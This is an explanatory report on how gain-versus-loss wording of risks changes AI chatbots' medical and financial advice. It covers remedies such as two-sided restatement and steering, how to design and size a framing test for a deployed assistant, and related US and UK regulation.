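A chatbot's instructions can affect whether it reinforces a user's view. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) recruited people who held common misconceptions about finance and randomly assigned them to four activities. Participants rated their belief in the misconception from −100 to 100 before and after the activity. The table shows each change compared with the change after an unrelated task, and the share of participants whose belief strengthened by at least 5 points.

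| Activity | Change in belief compared with the unrelated task | Became more convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot told to correct the misconception | −49 points | about 8% |
| Talking to a chatbot told only to discuss it | +2 points (not significant) | about 28% |
| Writing down reasons for believing it | +1 point (not significant) | about 20% |
| Unrelated task | 0 | about 11% |

The chatbot instructed to correct people was very effective. In a separate experiment with a similar chatbot, the improvement lasted at least ten days. Without those instructions, the conversation left more than a quarter of people more convinced. The average belief barely changed, so others presumably became less convinced.

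Ross and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o itself was inconsistent. They asked it five times whether it agreed with each of several misconceptions, and some of its ratings changed between agreement and disagreement. A user who merely discussed a mistaken belief could therefore get an answer that supported it.

When the chatbot's answers matched the user's level of financial knowledge, beliefs shifted by about 54 points. Answers pitched well below that level shifted beliefs by 29 points less, and users found them less convincing.

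These results suggest that models could help counteract users' mistakes, but a framed risk can be accurate. If a user correctly says an investment has "a 20% chance of losing money", a chatbot told to correct false beliefs would find nothing to correct. It would need a different instruction, such as to also state the 80% chance of not losing money. The experiment also measured beliefs rather than actions, and as the donation study showed, persuasive advice doesn't always change what people do.

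### The missing experiment

None of these studies both varied the gain or loss wording of the user's question and measured the user's decision with and without the model's answer. Pilli and Nallur measured framing effects in people, but their chatbot gave no advice. Maier and colleagues compared decisions with and without advice, but didn't vary the frame. The students in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment read information cards, not model recommendations.

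A direct test would need four groups: gain wording with and without a model, and loss wording with and without a model. Amplification would be the gap between gain and loss wording with a model, minus the same gap without one.

Detecting amplification takes many participants, because chance variation in all four groups adds up. With n people in each group and choices split about evenly, the standard error of the result is about 1/√n. An 80% chance of detecting 10 points of amplification at the usual 5% significance level requires a standard error of about 3.6 points, which means roughly 780 people per group. The total is a little over 3,100, nearly twice as many as Pilli and Nallur recruited.

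## What reduces framing sensitivity?

The most effective remedy tested on gain and loss wording is two-sided restatement, which means stating both complementary probabilities of a risk. In FrameBench-HPS, the benchmark of high-stakes advice, it cut category changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. An instruction to ignore the wording cut them only to 22.8%. Researchers have tested most other remedies on different biases, so those results are weaker evidence about framing.

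### Rewriting the risk

Suppose a patient writes, "My surgeon says 8% of people get a serious complication in the month after this operation. Should I have it?" Two-sided restatement then takes four steps:

1. Find the stated probability and what it refers to. Here it is an 8% chance of a serious complication, among people who have this operation, within a month.
2. Subtract it from 100%, which gives 92%.
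3. Write both figures in a fixed sentence: "In the month after the operation, 92 of every 100 patients have no serious complication and 8 have one."
4. Put this sentence in place of the patient's own, leave the rest of the message alone, and ask the model for advice.

A patient who had written that 92% avoid a serious complication would end up with the same sentence.

The steps are the same for an investor who writes that a fund has a 15% chance of being worth less than they paid after five years. The fixed sentence would be "After five years, there is an 85% chance that the fund is worth at least what you paid and a 15% chance that it is worth less." It needs "at least" because the investor might break even.

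Finding the probability in a user's message is likely the hardest step in practice. Zhang and colleagues wrote the probabilities into their prompts, so they always knew the number and what it referred to. A real service would have to extract it from whatever the user typed, and models often overlook the word "not". If the software read "a 40% chance that it will not work" as a 40% chance of success, the model would base its advice on the wrong odds, which is worse than a framing effect.

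Some statements can't be restated without more information.

| What the user writes | Problem | What the service should ask |
|---|---|---|
| "The fund has a 20% chance of losing money" | The other 80% combines profits with breaking even | How likely is each outcome? |
| "The bond has a 5% chance of default" | Neither 5% nor 95% has a time period | Over how many years? |
| "The drug cuts the risk by 30%" | The remaining 70% isn't the chance of anything | What is the risk without the drug? |

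Suppose the fund has a 50% chance of a profit, a 30% chance of breaking even and a 20% chance of a loss. One investor mentions the 50% chance of a profit and another mentions the 20% chance of a loss. Both are right. After restatement, the first prompt gives a 50% chance of a profit and a 50% chance of no profit, while the second gives a 20% chance of a loss and an 80% chance of no loss, so the prompts still differ.

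A missing time period is easier to overlook because the restated sentence looks complete without it. If the bond has a 5% chance of default each year, it has about a 40% chance of default over ten years (1 − 0.95^10). "A 95% chance of no default and a 5% chance of default" would badly mislead an investor who plans to hold it for a decade.

A description of a drug's benefit should say how many patients get the illness and how many avoid it, both with and without the drug. If the drug cuts the risk from 10% to 7%, then 10 of every 100 patients get the illness without it and 90 avoid it, while 7 get the illness with it and 93 avoid it.

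### What the experiment shows

Zhang and colleagues tested both remedies on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the 32 scenarios they had rewritten in a conversational style. The instruction, placed before the user's message, told the model to identify both probabilities, base its advice on them and on the facts of the case, disregard whether the phrasing was positive or negative, and point out any necessary information that was missing.

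| Measure | No remedy | Instruction to ignore wording | Two-sided restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category change | 34.20% | 22.83% | 6.68% |
| Direct reversal | 0.52% | 1.56% | 0.35% |
| Rise in rated risk under loss wording (1–5 scale) | 0.363 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Average difference in stated confidence (1–5 scale) | 0.477 | 0.400 | 0.145 |

Much of restatement's success comes from making the gain and loss prompts practically identical. It replaced the gain sentence and the loss sentence with the same sentence, and the rest of the prompt was already the same. Even when Zhang and colleagues repeated a prompt without changing the frame, the answers disagreed 7.1% of the time.

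The two prompts would have matched just as well if a program had rewritten every risk only as a chance of success, or only as a chance of failure. So the experiment shows that a service can remove the user's frame, but not that giving a model both probabilities helps it weigh them.

The fixed sentence may also frame the risk, because it always gave the chance of a positive outcome first. A developer could check this by reversing the order and seeing whether the advice changes. If it does, the developer's choice of order frames the risk for every user.

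Restatement can also make advice more consistent but less accurate. Suppose a model recommends a bad investment in 60% of runs under gain wording and 20% under loss wording, an average error rate of 40%. If restatement makes it recommend the investment in 60% of runs under either wording, the framing gap disappears but the average error rate rises to 60%.

Instructing the model to ignore wording was a harder test, because the model still saw different prompts. The instruction removed about 11 of the roughly 27 points of disagreement that ordinary variation couldn't explain. Arithmetic errors probably didn't cause the remaining disagreement, since these models can easily convert a 40% chance of failure into a 60% chance of success.

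With the instruction, direct reversals rose from about 6 to 18 of 1,152 pairs. Zhang and colleagues don't consider this increase reliable, but it is worth checking in a larger test because a reversal is the most serious kind of change. Asking models to mention missing information may also have made them more likely to answer "uncertain" in both frames, since most of the scenarios leave out important facts.

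### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues added one sentence to the start of their prompts, telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across their twelve models, this increased rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. The models were also 11 percentage points more likely to describe their reasoning as analytical, which might lead users to trust the answers more than the improvement justifies.

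More detailed help didn't work. Bini and colleagues gave the models a four-step procedure:

1. List every final amount of wealth, including what the investor already has.
2. Work out the utility of each amount, with each extra dollar adding less than the one before.
3. Multiply each utility by its probability.
4. Add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total.

This procedure solves the endowment problem, where both versions come down to a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 and $2,000. With the square root of wealth as the utility, the sure option scores 38.7 and the gamble 38.2, so the sure option is better in both versions. But on three questions about prospect theory, the share of rational answers was about 10 points lower with the procedure than with the rational-investor sentence alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The models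 had little room to follow the steps if the answer format still put the choice before a short explanation.

Giving the model a summary of prospect theory, with instructions to avoid the human mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by about 29 points. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Another possibility is that describing how people choose makes a model more likely to choose that way.

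Only one of the three questions, the endowment problem, has gain and loss versions with the same final outcomes, and Bini and colleagues don't report its results separately. So these figures can't show how much any prompt reduced framing effects.

General warnings about bias have also worked poorly in other studies. Wang and Redelmeier's warning barely reduced bias in clinical cases. In Huang and colleagues' CogBias experiments, prompts meant to counter bias made three models 4.4% less accurate on judgment problems such as anchoring and sunk costs, although the same approach greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list.

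Naming particular mistakes worked better in investment advice. Winder and colleagues first had the user tell ChatGPT that they didn't want to pay management fees. Fees didn't fall significantly, and more than 48% of the money still went into individual shares or actively managed funds. They then tried a broader request to avoid common mistakes, including poor diversification and active management. This had several effects:

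- The share in US assets fell by more than 10%, to about 80%, compared with 59% in the world index fund.
- The share in active investments fell by more than 32%.
- The tendency to chase recent trends was no longer significantly different from the index fund's.

The broader request named several of the problems that the researchers later measured, so an investor would need to know about those problems in advance to write it. The request didn't improve risk-adjusted returns. The experiment also didn't vary gain and loss wording, so it is only indirect evidence that a specific instruction, such as "state both probabilities", might work better than a general appeal to be rational.

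### Making the model consider the opposite frame

A model could also revise its answer after rewriting the question in the opposite frame. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) does this for questions about social stereotypes. The model answers the question, rewrites it in the opposite frame, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

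If a patient writes that 10% of people die in an operation, the model would also consider the version in which 90% survive. Unlike restatement, this leaves the original wording in the conversation, so the model may still answer the two versions differently.

Lim and colleagues tested DeFrame on eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. One test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people in short stories. They used only questions whose story doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is always "unknown". DeFrame reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative questions by 92% on average.

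It also reduced the bias itself by 93%. A method that makes a model choose "unknown" more often will shrink both the bias in each frame and the difference between frames. That is fine when "unknown" is always correct, but a patient choosing between two treatments may need a recommendation.

The benefit of the opposite frame also varied. Simply having Llama 3.1 8B revise its answer reduced the difference on disability questions from 12.3 points to 2.1, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. On gender questions, the full method reduced the difference only from 3.9 points to 2.5. Some of the pairs in this research also aren't strictly equivalent. For example, Lim and colleagues treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of the same stereotype, but a person can be both rational and emotional.

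Zhang and colleagues cite DeFrame as part of the motivation for their remedies, but they didn't test it. Its effect on how models respond to survival and mortality figures, or to chances of profit and loss, is therefore unknown.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Steering is the only one of these remedies that acts inside the model. To find the pattern to remove, Huang and colleagues compared the average internal activity on prompts that encouraged a bias with the average on prompts that discouraged it. They then subtracted a multiple of the difference:

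new activity = old activity − α × (average when encouraged − average when discouraged)

Steering Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B by subtracting learned bias patterns reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Subtracting a random pattern also reduced bias, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better. A pattern learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on another. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual behaviour rather than from removing a particular bias.

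When steered against judgment biases, Qwen lost much of its accuracy on other tests, while Llama lost less than 1 point on average. Steering hasn't been tested on gain and loss wording. It also requires access to a model's internals, which a hospital or bank doesn't have if it uses a closed model over the internet. The hospital or bank could still restate a risk before sending the question.

### Showing people both figures

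People who write for patients have faced the same problem for much longer. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* describes a postal survey of doctors and recently hospitalised patients in Geneva. Of the 1,431 doctors who were sent the survey, 56% replied, as did 65% of the 1,121 patients. Respondents all read about an invented trial of a new drug, but the researchers randomly varied how they presented the results. The table shows how many people rated the new drug as more effective than the old one.

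| Results as presented | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of 96% with the new drug and 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality of 4% with the new drug and 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Mortality reduced by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Mortality figures made the new drug look better here, probably because a fall from 6% to 4% seems larger than a rise from 94% to 96%. Describing outcomes as losses can therefore favour a treatment when the question is how many deaths it prevents. Doctors were about as easily influenced as patients, which surprised the researchers.

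According to the article, people made the most accurate decisions when they saw all three descriptions. This is reasonable in principle, since they had the most information, but the survey had no independent measure of accuracy, and the researchers used this group's answers as the standard for judging the others. People who saw only mortality figures gave almost the same answers as the fully informed group, so the result doesn't show that all three descriptions are necessary.

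It also doesn't show that readers combined the figures correctly. The plain average of the three separate results is 71.3% for doctors and 69.3% for patients, close to the 69.8% and 71.2% in the fully informed groups. Readers may have worked out the real benefit, or they may have roughly averaged three conflicting impressions.

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, a set of criteria for materials that help patients choose a treatment, also recommend showing both positive and negative frames, such as survival and death rates. This is good practice but may not remove the effect completely, since DeKay still found a gap of about 10 points with fully described options.

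A service could also include the fixed sentence in its answer, because restating the risk for the model doesn't guarantee that the user sees both figures. This would take almost no extra work, and a patient who had only the mortality rate would then see the survival rate too.

Framing can help protect users from a model's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told participants in a medical task either how often an AI system was right or how often it was wrong. Those told how often it was wrong were less likely to follow its incorrect recommendations. A hospital would also need to know whether such a warning makes people reject correct advice.

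### What if the user is afraid?

A model that ignored everything negative in a message would give consistent but poor advice, because a client's attitude to risk should change what it recommends, sometimes by a lot. In Winder and colleagues' study, the share of the portfolio in the most heavily traded stocks fell as low as 0.67% for investors who said they were unwilling to take many risks, compared with 38.18% for those willing to take a lot of risk. Copilot put more than 46% of the cautious investors' money into government-related investments such as bond funds.

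The instruction to ignore wording could cause this problem. A model told to use the facts of the case and disregard negative phrasing might disregard "I'm terrified of losing my savings," which is both negative phrasing and a fact about the client. Zhang and colleagues didn't allow any new emotion in their conversational prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether the instruction makes a model less responsive to fear.

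Two-sided restatement is safer if the program replaces only the statement of the probability. Suppose a patient writes, "I'm frightened of surgery, and 10% of people die in this operation." The model should receive, "I'm frightened of surgery, and 90% of people survive this operation while 10% die." If the program instead summarises the whole message in neutral language, it may remove the patient's reason for preferring another treatment.

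A user's choice of frame can hint weakly at their feelings, and restatement removes that hint. A service can make up for this by asking how the user would feel about a complication or cope with losing the money.

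## How should a deployment be tested?

A hospital or financial adviser can test its assistant by presenting each decision its users face twice, once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, and comparing the advice. The hospital or adviser will probably have to build the test itself. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed finance researchers and practitioners for *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, and 74% of the 50 who answered every required question said ready-to-use evaluation tools were scarce or non-existent.

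A basic protocol looks like this:

1. Write down the measures, the equivalence margin and what will happen if the assistant fails.
2. Collect decisions that real users bring to the service.
3. Write each one in gain and loss wording, and change nothing else.
4. Ask experts to check that both versions give the same facts.
5. Run each version at least three times through the finished product, in a new conversation each time.
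6. Label the answers without knowing which wording produced them.
7. Compare the two wordings with each other, and compare repeated runs of the same wording.
8. Ask experts whether the advice was right.
9. Repeat the test whenever the model or the product changes.

### Collecting decisions and writing the pairs

A hospital could start with questions that patients have already typed, after removing identifying details. It should count how many state a risk. If only one in 50 does, users' framing of probabilities affects few people, and the documents that the assistant retrieves may matter more.

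The test questions should include some about decisions that turned out badly. Kong and colleagues warn that financial tests often leave out companies that failed or left the stock market, which makes a model look safer than it is. An adviser who collects questions only from current clients about current funds would make a similar mistake, because clients who lost money may have left and the worst funds may have closed.

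It also helps to collect two sets of decisions. A random sample of real questions shows how often the wording affects users. But many of those questions will have obvious answers that no wording could change, so a second set of close decisions is better at showing whether the model is sensitive at all. The results should stay separate, since a 20-point gap on close decisions might be a 2-point gap across everything users ask.

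Suppose a patient writes, "My surgeon says 6% of people need another operation within ten years of a knee replacement. Should I have it?" The other version would say that 94% of people don't need another operation within ten years and keep the rest of the message the same.

For FrameBench-HPS, Zhang and colleagues first used a program to check that the two probabilities in each pair added up to 100%. Two annotators then read all 240 scenarios to check that both versions described the same decision, outcome and consequences, and that neither contained extra words that made the outcome sound more or less severe. Zhang and colleagues revised and rechecked any scenario that failed. A hospital should have clinicians compare the versions, because someone without medical training might not notice that "alive after five years" and "did not die of the disease" count different people.

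A test should vary its phrasing from one scenario to the next so that the result doesn't depend on a single template. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment with information cards, GPT-4o-mini's framing gap differed by 35 to 48 points between the original scenarios and paraphrases that kept the same numbers and frame.

A test should also vary the probabilities. In FrameBench-HPS, loss wording raised the models' risk ratings about five times as much when the chance of success was 20% as when it was 80%. That benchmark excludes probabilities close to 0% or 100% by design, but hospitals often discuss complications that affect one patient in 100 or fewer. A hospital's test should include risks this small, because results for a 20% or 40% chance of failure may not apply to them.

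Famous test problems are a poor choice because models have probably seen them in training. Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak scenario, for example, closely resembles the classic disease problem. A hospital that had tested GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o only on that scenario would have learned little about how either model responds to other decisions.

### Testing the whole product

Most published experiments send a prompt to a model and record the answer. A deployed assistant also has standing instructions, may search for documents and may remember earlier conversations. The test should therefore use the same interface and settings as users do, including whether the model's thinking is on. Memory must be off, or each run needs a new account. Otherwise the assistant might see the gain version of a question before answering the loss version.

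Testers should run the two versions at about the same time and in random order. If they ran all the gain versions on Monday and all the loss versions on Thursday, an unannounced model update on Wednesday could look like a framing effect.

If the assistant uses search, the wording of a question can change which documents it finds. "6% need another operation" might bring up a page about complications, while "94% don't" might bring up a page about recovery. The tester should therefore save the documents retrieved in each run, then repeat the test with the same documents for both wordings. If the framing gap disappears, the search caused it, and a different model probably wouldn't help.

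Saving links isn't enough. Kong and colleagues note that many online documents change after publication but keep their original dates, so a tester who follows a link three months later may read a different text from the one the assistant used.

Real users also ask follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues didn't test multi-turn conversations, but in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, the difference between hopeful and doubtful questions was larger in four-turn conversations than in single questions. In a simple test, the user states the risk in the first message and asks for a recommendation three messages later. The user's later messages should be identical in both versions and make sense whatever the assistant says, such as "How long does recovery take?" rather than "Thanks for recommending it."

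If the product fails, the tester can remove its parts one at a time to find the cause. For example, a broker might find a gap of 3 points for the bare model, 4 points with the standing instructions and 15 points with search. These numbers are invented, but with results like these the broker would know to examine search first.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
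|---|---|---|
| Framing gap | Share recommending the option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording | Changes in opposite directions, which cancel out |
| Category change | Share of gain-loss pairs with different answers (yes, no or uncertain) | Whether ordinary variation caused the difference |
| Direct reversal | Share of gain-loss pairs that go from yes to no or from no to yes | Changes to or from "uncertain" |
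| Same-frame disagreement | Share of repeated runs with identical wording that give different answers | Any effect of the frame, since it is only a baseline |
| Shift in described risk | Average risk rating of answers to loss wording minus the average for gain wording | Whether readers would act differently |

The last measure is useful when the recommendation stays the same but the explanation doesn't. An assistant might recommend an operation in both frames but call it "very safe" in one and "a serious undertaking" in the other. Raters should score each answer without knowing which frame was used, so the tester should first hide any numbers that reveal it.

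Testers also need a rule for handling refusals and failed runs. If an assistant declines to answer 10% of loss-worded questions and the tester leaves those questions out of the analysis, the test may miss the framing effect that matters most to users.

A framing gap of zero can hide many changes. Here are two invented assistants, each tested on 100 pairs:

| Gain wording | Loss wording | Assistant A | Assistant B |
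|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 40 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 20 |
| No | No | 40 | 20 |

Both assistants say yes to 60 of the 100 questions in each frame, so both have a framing gap of zero. Assistant A never changes its answer, but Assistant B reverses its advice on 40 of the questions when the frame changes.

The cause could be framing if the test mixed attribute framing with risky choices, because loss wording tends to push answers in opposite directions on the two kinds of question. It could also be ordinary variation between runs. If Assistant B contradicts itself in about 40% of repeated runs with identical wording, framing isn't the cause, but the assistant's advice is still too unreliable to use.

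Each version needs several runs so that a tester can see how much disagreement the frame adds to the disagreement between runs of the same version. Zhang and colleagues used three runs per version, which gives three comparisons within each frame and nine between the two frames.

### How many scenarios are enough?

A small test might miss a framing gap of 15 points, so finding no significant gap doesn't show that an assistant is consistent. The assistant should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap falls within the equivalence margin, as in Chandramouli and Gernand's study.

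Suppose each scenario gives one pair of answers, one under gain wording and one under loss wording. The pair scores +1 if the assistant recommends the option only under gain wording, −1 if it does so only under loss wording, and 0 if the answers match. The average score is the framing gap. If the true gap is zero, +1 and −1 are equally likely, and the variance of the score is d, the share of pairs whose answers differ. The standard error of the average with n pairs is √(d/n).

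The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap. The measured gap will also miss the true value by chance, and in 80% of tests it will be within 1.28 standard errors of it. The margin m has to leave room for both, which gives:

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × d / m²

For d, a tester could start with 0.07, about the rate at which answers to identical prompts disagreed in Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs. With a 10-point margin:

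n ≈ 10.5 × 0.07 / 0.10² ≈ 74 pairs

With a 5-point margin, it is about 294. Halving the margin always quadruples the number of pairs.

| Share of pairs that differ (d) | 10-point margin | 5-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 74 | 294 | 1,838 |
| 20% | 210 | 840 | 5,249 |
| 32% | 336 | 1,344 | 8,399 |

The top row is optimistic because it assumes the wording adds nothing to ordinary variation. The bottom row uses roughly the rate of category changes in FrameBench-HPS. An assistant with that many changes could still have a gap of zero if the changes cancelled out, but showing that would take far more scenarios. Such an assistant should probably fail on category changes anyway.

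The formula also assumes that the true gap is zero. If the gap is really 5 points, an assistant with 7% of its pairs differing would need about 212 pairs, not 74, for an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin. With 74 pairs, only about five would differ, too few for the formula to be accurate. I would treat 74 as a minimum and use a simulation or an exact method to plan a test that small.

These numbers apply to each result the tester wants to report. With a 5-point margin, a hospital that wants separate passes for surgery, cancer care, heart disease and pregnancy needs about 294 pairs for each, or 1,176 in total.

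### Why repeated runs don't count as new scenarios

Running ten scenarios 30 times each would produce 300 pairs, but it would measure the framing gap only for those ten scenarios, however precisely, and users will ask about thousands of other decisions. An assistant might give the same advice about knee replacement under either framing but change its advice about chemotherapy, and repeating the knee question wouldn't reveal this.

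A standard formula shows how much information the extra runs add. With k scenarios and r runs of each:

effective number of pairs = k × r / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the effect of wording is across runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if those runs are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they are identical. With ρ at 0.5, which is only an assumption, 300 pairs of runs are worth:

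| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 19 |
| 100 | 3 | 150 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 |

Once there are enough repeated runs to measure same-frame disagreement, new scenarios are therefore the best use of a limited budget. Small variations, such as the same knee operation at four probability levels or for patients aged 61, 62 and 63, are still mostly one scenario.

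The analysis also has to account for variation between scenarios. Zhang and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the 240 scenarios, keeping the results for all models and probability levels within each scenario together. Chandramouli and Gernand resampled individual runs, and they acknowledge that their intervals mainly reflect variation between runs and don't show how much the results would change with new scenarios.

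*Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (CFA Institute, September 2026) reports tests of nine OpenAI models with 900 prompts each. The 8,100 prompts covered only ten scenarios, including credit defaults, stress tests and client retention (the share of clients who stayed with a firm). Positive and negative wording had the strongest and most consistent effects on how the models judged client retention and drawdowns, which are falls in an investment's value from its peak. A firm that had tested only the other eight scenarios could have badly underestimated the effect of wording.

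### Choosing the margin

No statistical rule says how large a framing gap is acceptable. It depends on how many people could be affected and how badly.

Suppose 4,000 patients a year ask a hospital's assistant about an operation, and half of them follow its advice. With a framing gap of 10 points, switching everyone from gain to loss wording would change about 200 decisions (4,000 × 0.5 × 0.10). With a gap of 2 points, it would change about 40. When one choice is clearly right, a 10-point gap also means an average error rate of at least 5% across the two wordings.

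A 10-point margin might be fine for advice people can easily undo, such as trying six weeks of physiotherapy. It seems too wide for an irreversible operation or for moving someone's whole pension. But a 2-point margin requires at least 1,838 different decisions, which few hospitals could collect and check. A hospital that can't run a test that large could have the assistant explain the options and leave the recommendation to a clinician.

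Direct reversals should have their own limit, because one patient could be told "yes" and another "no" about the same operation. If n independent scenarios produce no reversals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 294 scenarios, that is about 1%.

The tester should set these limits before seeing any results. Of the 24 gaps in Chandramouli and Gernand's main comparison, none fell wholly within 5 points, two within 10 and six within 15, so a tester who chose the margin afterwards could choose how many passed. Chandramouli and Gernand set the 10-point margin in a written plan before collecting 11,159 of their 11,519 analysed runs.

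The plan should also specify which scenarios count and the weight of each. When every topic had equal weight in both frames, GPT-4.1 passed only if it could open four cards. When Chandramouli and Gernand included all the paraphrases, which gave some scenarios three times the weight of others, GPT-4.1 passed with two cards.

Finally, the plan needs an inconclusive result as well as pass and fail. If the margin is 10 points, a gap of 6 points with an interval from 1 to 11 is inconclusive because the interval extends past the margin, and testers should test more scenarios.

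### Is the advice right?

An assistant can pass all of these tests and still give bad advice, so experts need to judge its recommendations. They should decide which answers are acceptable before they see the assistant's, since a fluent answer could sway them. They should also be able to call two answers reasonable, or say that the question needs more information. At least two experts should judge each scenario independently, because a hospital needs to know how often they disagree.

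The experts could also be sensitive to framing, as the physicians in the 1982 lung cancer experiment were. Showing every expert both probabilities, with the order reversed for half of the experts, would reduce this problem.

The experts' judgements also help to interpret changes in the assistant's advice. If the assistant recommends an operation under gain wording but is uncertain under loss wording, the experts may judge that the uncertain answer was right because the question left out the patient's heart condition. The best fix would be to make the assistant ask about the patient's health under both wordings. Just making the answers match could produce the wrong answer under both.

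### Stress tests for other weaknesses

A change of framing is one of many small changes to a question that can alter the answer. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested how easily automated agents could mislead models such as o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The agents had up to five rounds to alter medical exam questions that a model had answered correctly, for example by adding a distracting story or an impossible measurement. The median model then got 94% of these questions wrong.

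This rate is much higher than the rate at which ordinary rewording changes advice, but the two shouldn't be compared, because the agents chose each change after reading the model's last answer and needed to succeed only once. Even a much simpler change, telling the models that more than one option could be correct, lowered their median score from 86% to 80%, and the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 fell by more than 35%.

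Other stress tests resemble things that users do by accident. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a test of ten models on 400 radiology questions. Adding a confident, expert-sounding but misleading statement cut average accuracy on the text-only questions from 84.8% to 63.7%. Dietrich, who led the study, points out that a radiologist could do this unintentionally by including an assumption in a question. Telling the models to find and ignore misleading cues restored only part of the lost accuracy.

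A hospital can reuse its framing scenarios for such tests by adding a sentence like "my last doctor was sure I should have it". It should report the results separately, because a doctor's opinion is new information and may be a good reason for the advice to change.

### Retesting after updates

A test result applies to one version of one product. Model providers sometimes change the model behind a name, so the tester should record the exact version that answered each question. Chandramouli and Gernand, for instance, asked OpenAI for "gpt-4.1" and logged that the version from April 14, 2025 had answered. They couldn't do this as fully for the three models they reached through another company, because their logs didn't show which provider handled each request.

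A new model, new standing instructions, a new collection of documents or a change to the software that restates risks could each affect the framing gap, so each is a reason to retest. It is best to run the old and new versions of the product on the same scenarios at the same time, so that the scenarios can't explain a difference in the results.

Some scenarios should stay unused until the final test. A team that keeps adjusting its instructions until the assistant passes on 300 scenarios may have fixed the assistant's behavior on only those 300. When Zhang and colleagues tested their remedies, they used eight scenarios for development and kept the other 32 for the results.

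Retesting takes little work once the scenarios exist. A test with 294 scenarios, two frames and three runs takes 1,764 conversations, which software can start and record automatically. Experts need more time to check the scenarios, but they only have to check each one once. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on every pair, checking 294 pairs takes 49 hours of their time in total.

Between tests, a service could also monitor live questions. Users almost never send the same question in both frames, so software could take a small random sample of real messages, reverse the frame and send the copies to the assistant without showing users the second answers. A sudden rise in disagreement between the original and reframed answers would be a reason to run the full test early. This monitoring needs the same privacy protection as any other use of patients' or clients' messages.

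### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Neither US nor UK regulators seem to require a framing test, though they have more general rules on testing and balanced information. The clearest recommendation comes from the CFA Institute, a professional body.

In medicine, the main recent US document is the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains which software for supporting medical decisions the agency regulates as a medical device. The FDA issued it on January 6 and replaced it with a new version on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the January 6 version didn't specifically mention artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. That version therefore set no test specific to language models.

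The FDA also plans to ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Hospitals may then have to rely more on their own tests. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that software for time-critical decisions is still subject to regulation as a device, and that the FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. To counter this, the FDA wants clinicians to review recommendations independently. That can catch bad advice, but a clinician who sees the answer to only one wording can't tell whether another wording would have changed it.

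The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. *GenAI*, a new section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms consider testing the reliability and accuracy of generative AI, recording which model version they used and when, and regularly checking its output for errors or bias. A framing test would fit these suggestions, but FINRA doesn't mention one. FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements.

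FINRA's existing rule on communications, *2210. Communications with the Public*, is binding. It requires firms' communications to be "fair and balanced" and to give "balanced treatment of risks and potential benefits". Firms also can't leave out a material fact if that would make the message misleading. The rule covers electronic messages, and FINRA says its communications rules can apply when firms use generative AI. A broker could therefore break the rule if its assistant told clients a fund's chance of a profit but left out its chance of a loss.

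However, the rule concerns what each message contains. An assistant could recommend the fund to a client who used gain wording and advise against it to a client who used loss wording, in two balanced answers. Neither message would look wrong on its own, so a compliance officer who checks messages one at a time would miss the framing effect.

Stating both probabilities can also create a legal problem for brokers, because "An 80% chance that the fund is worth at least what you paid in five years" may count as a projection of performance, which FINRA Rule 2210 has generally prohibited. Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance* reports that the SEC approved a limited exception in October 2026. Firms that use the exception must explain their assumptions, their methods and the risks of relying on the projection, and must ensure that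 the projection is relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals. FINRA intends the exception mainly for investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate such figures, so a broker should take legal advice before its assistant restates forecasts for the general public.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has long required firms' communications to be fair, clear and not misleading. Since 2023, its Consumer Duty has also required firms, where appropriate, to test whether retail customers can understand their communications. These tests don't measure a model's consistency, but a firm could use the same scenarios to test that too.

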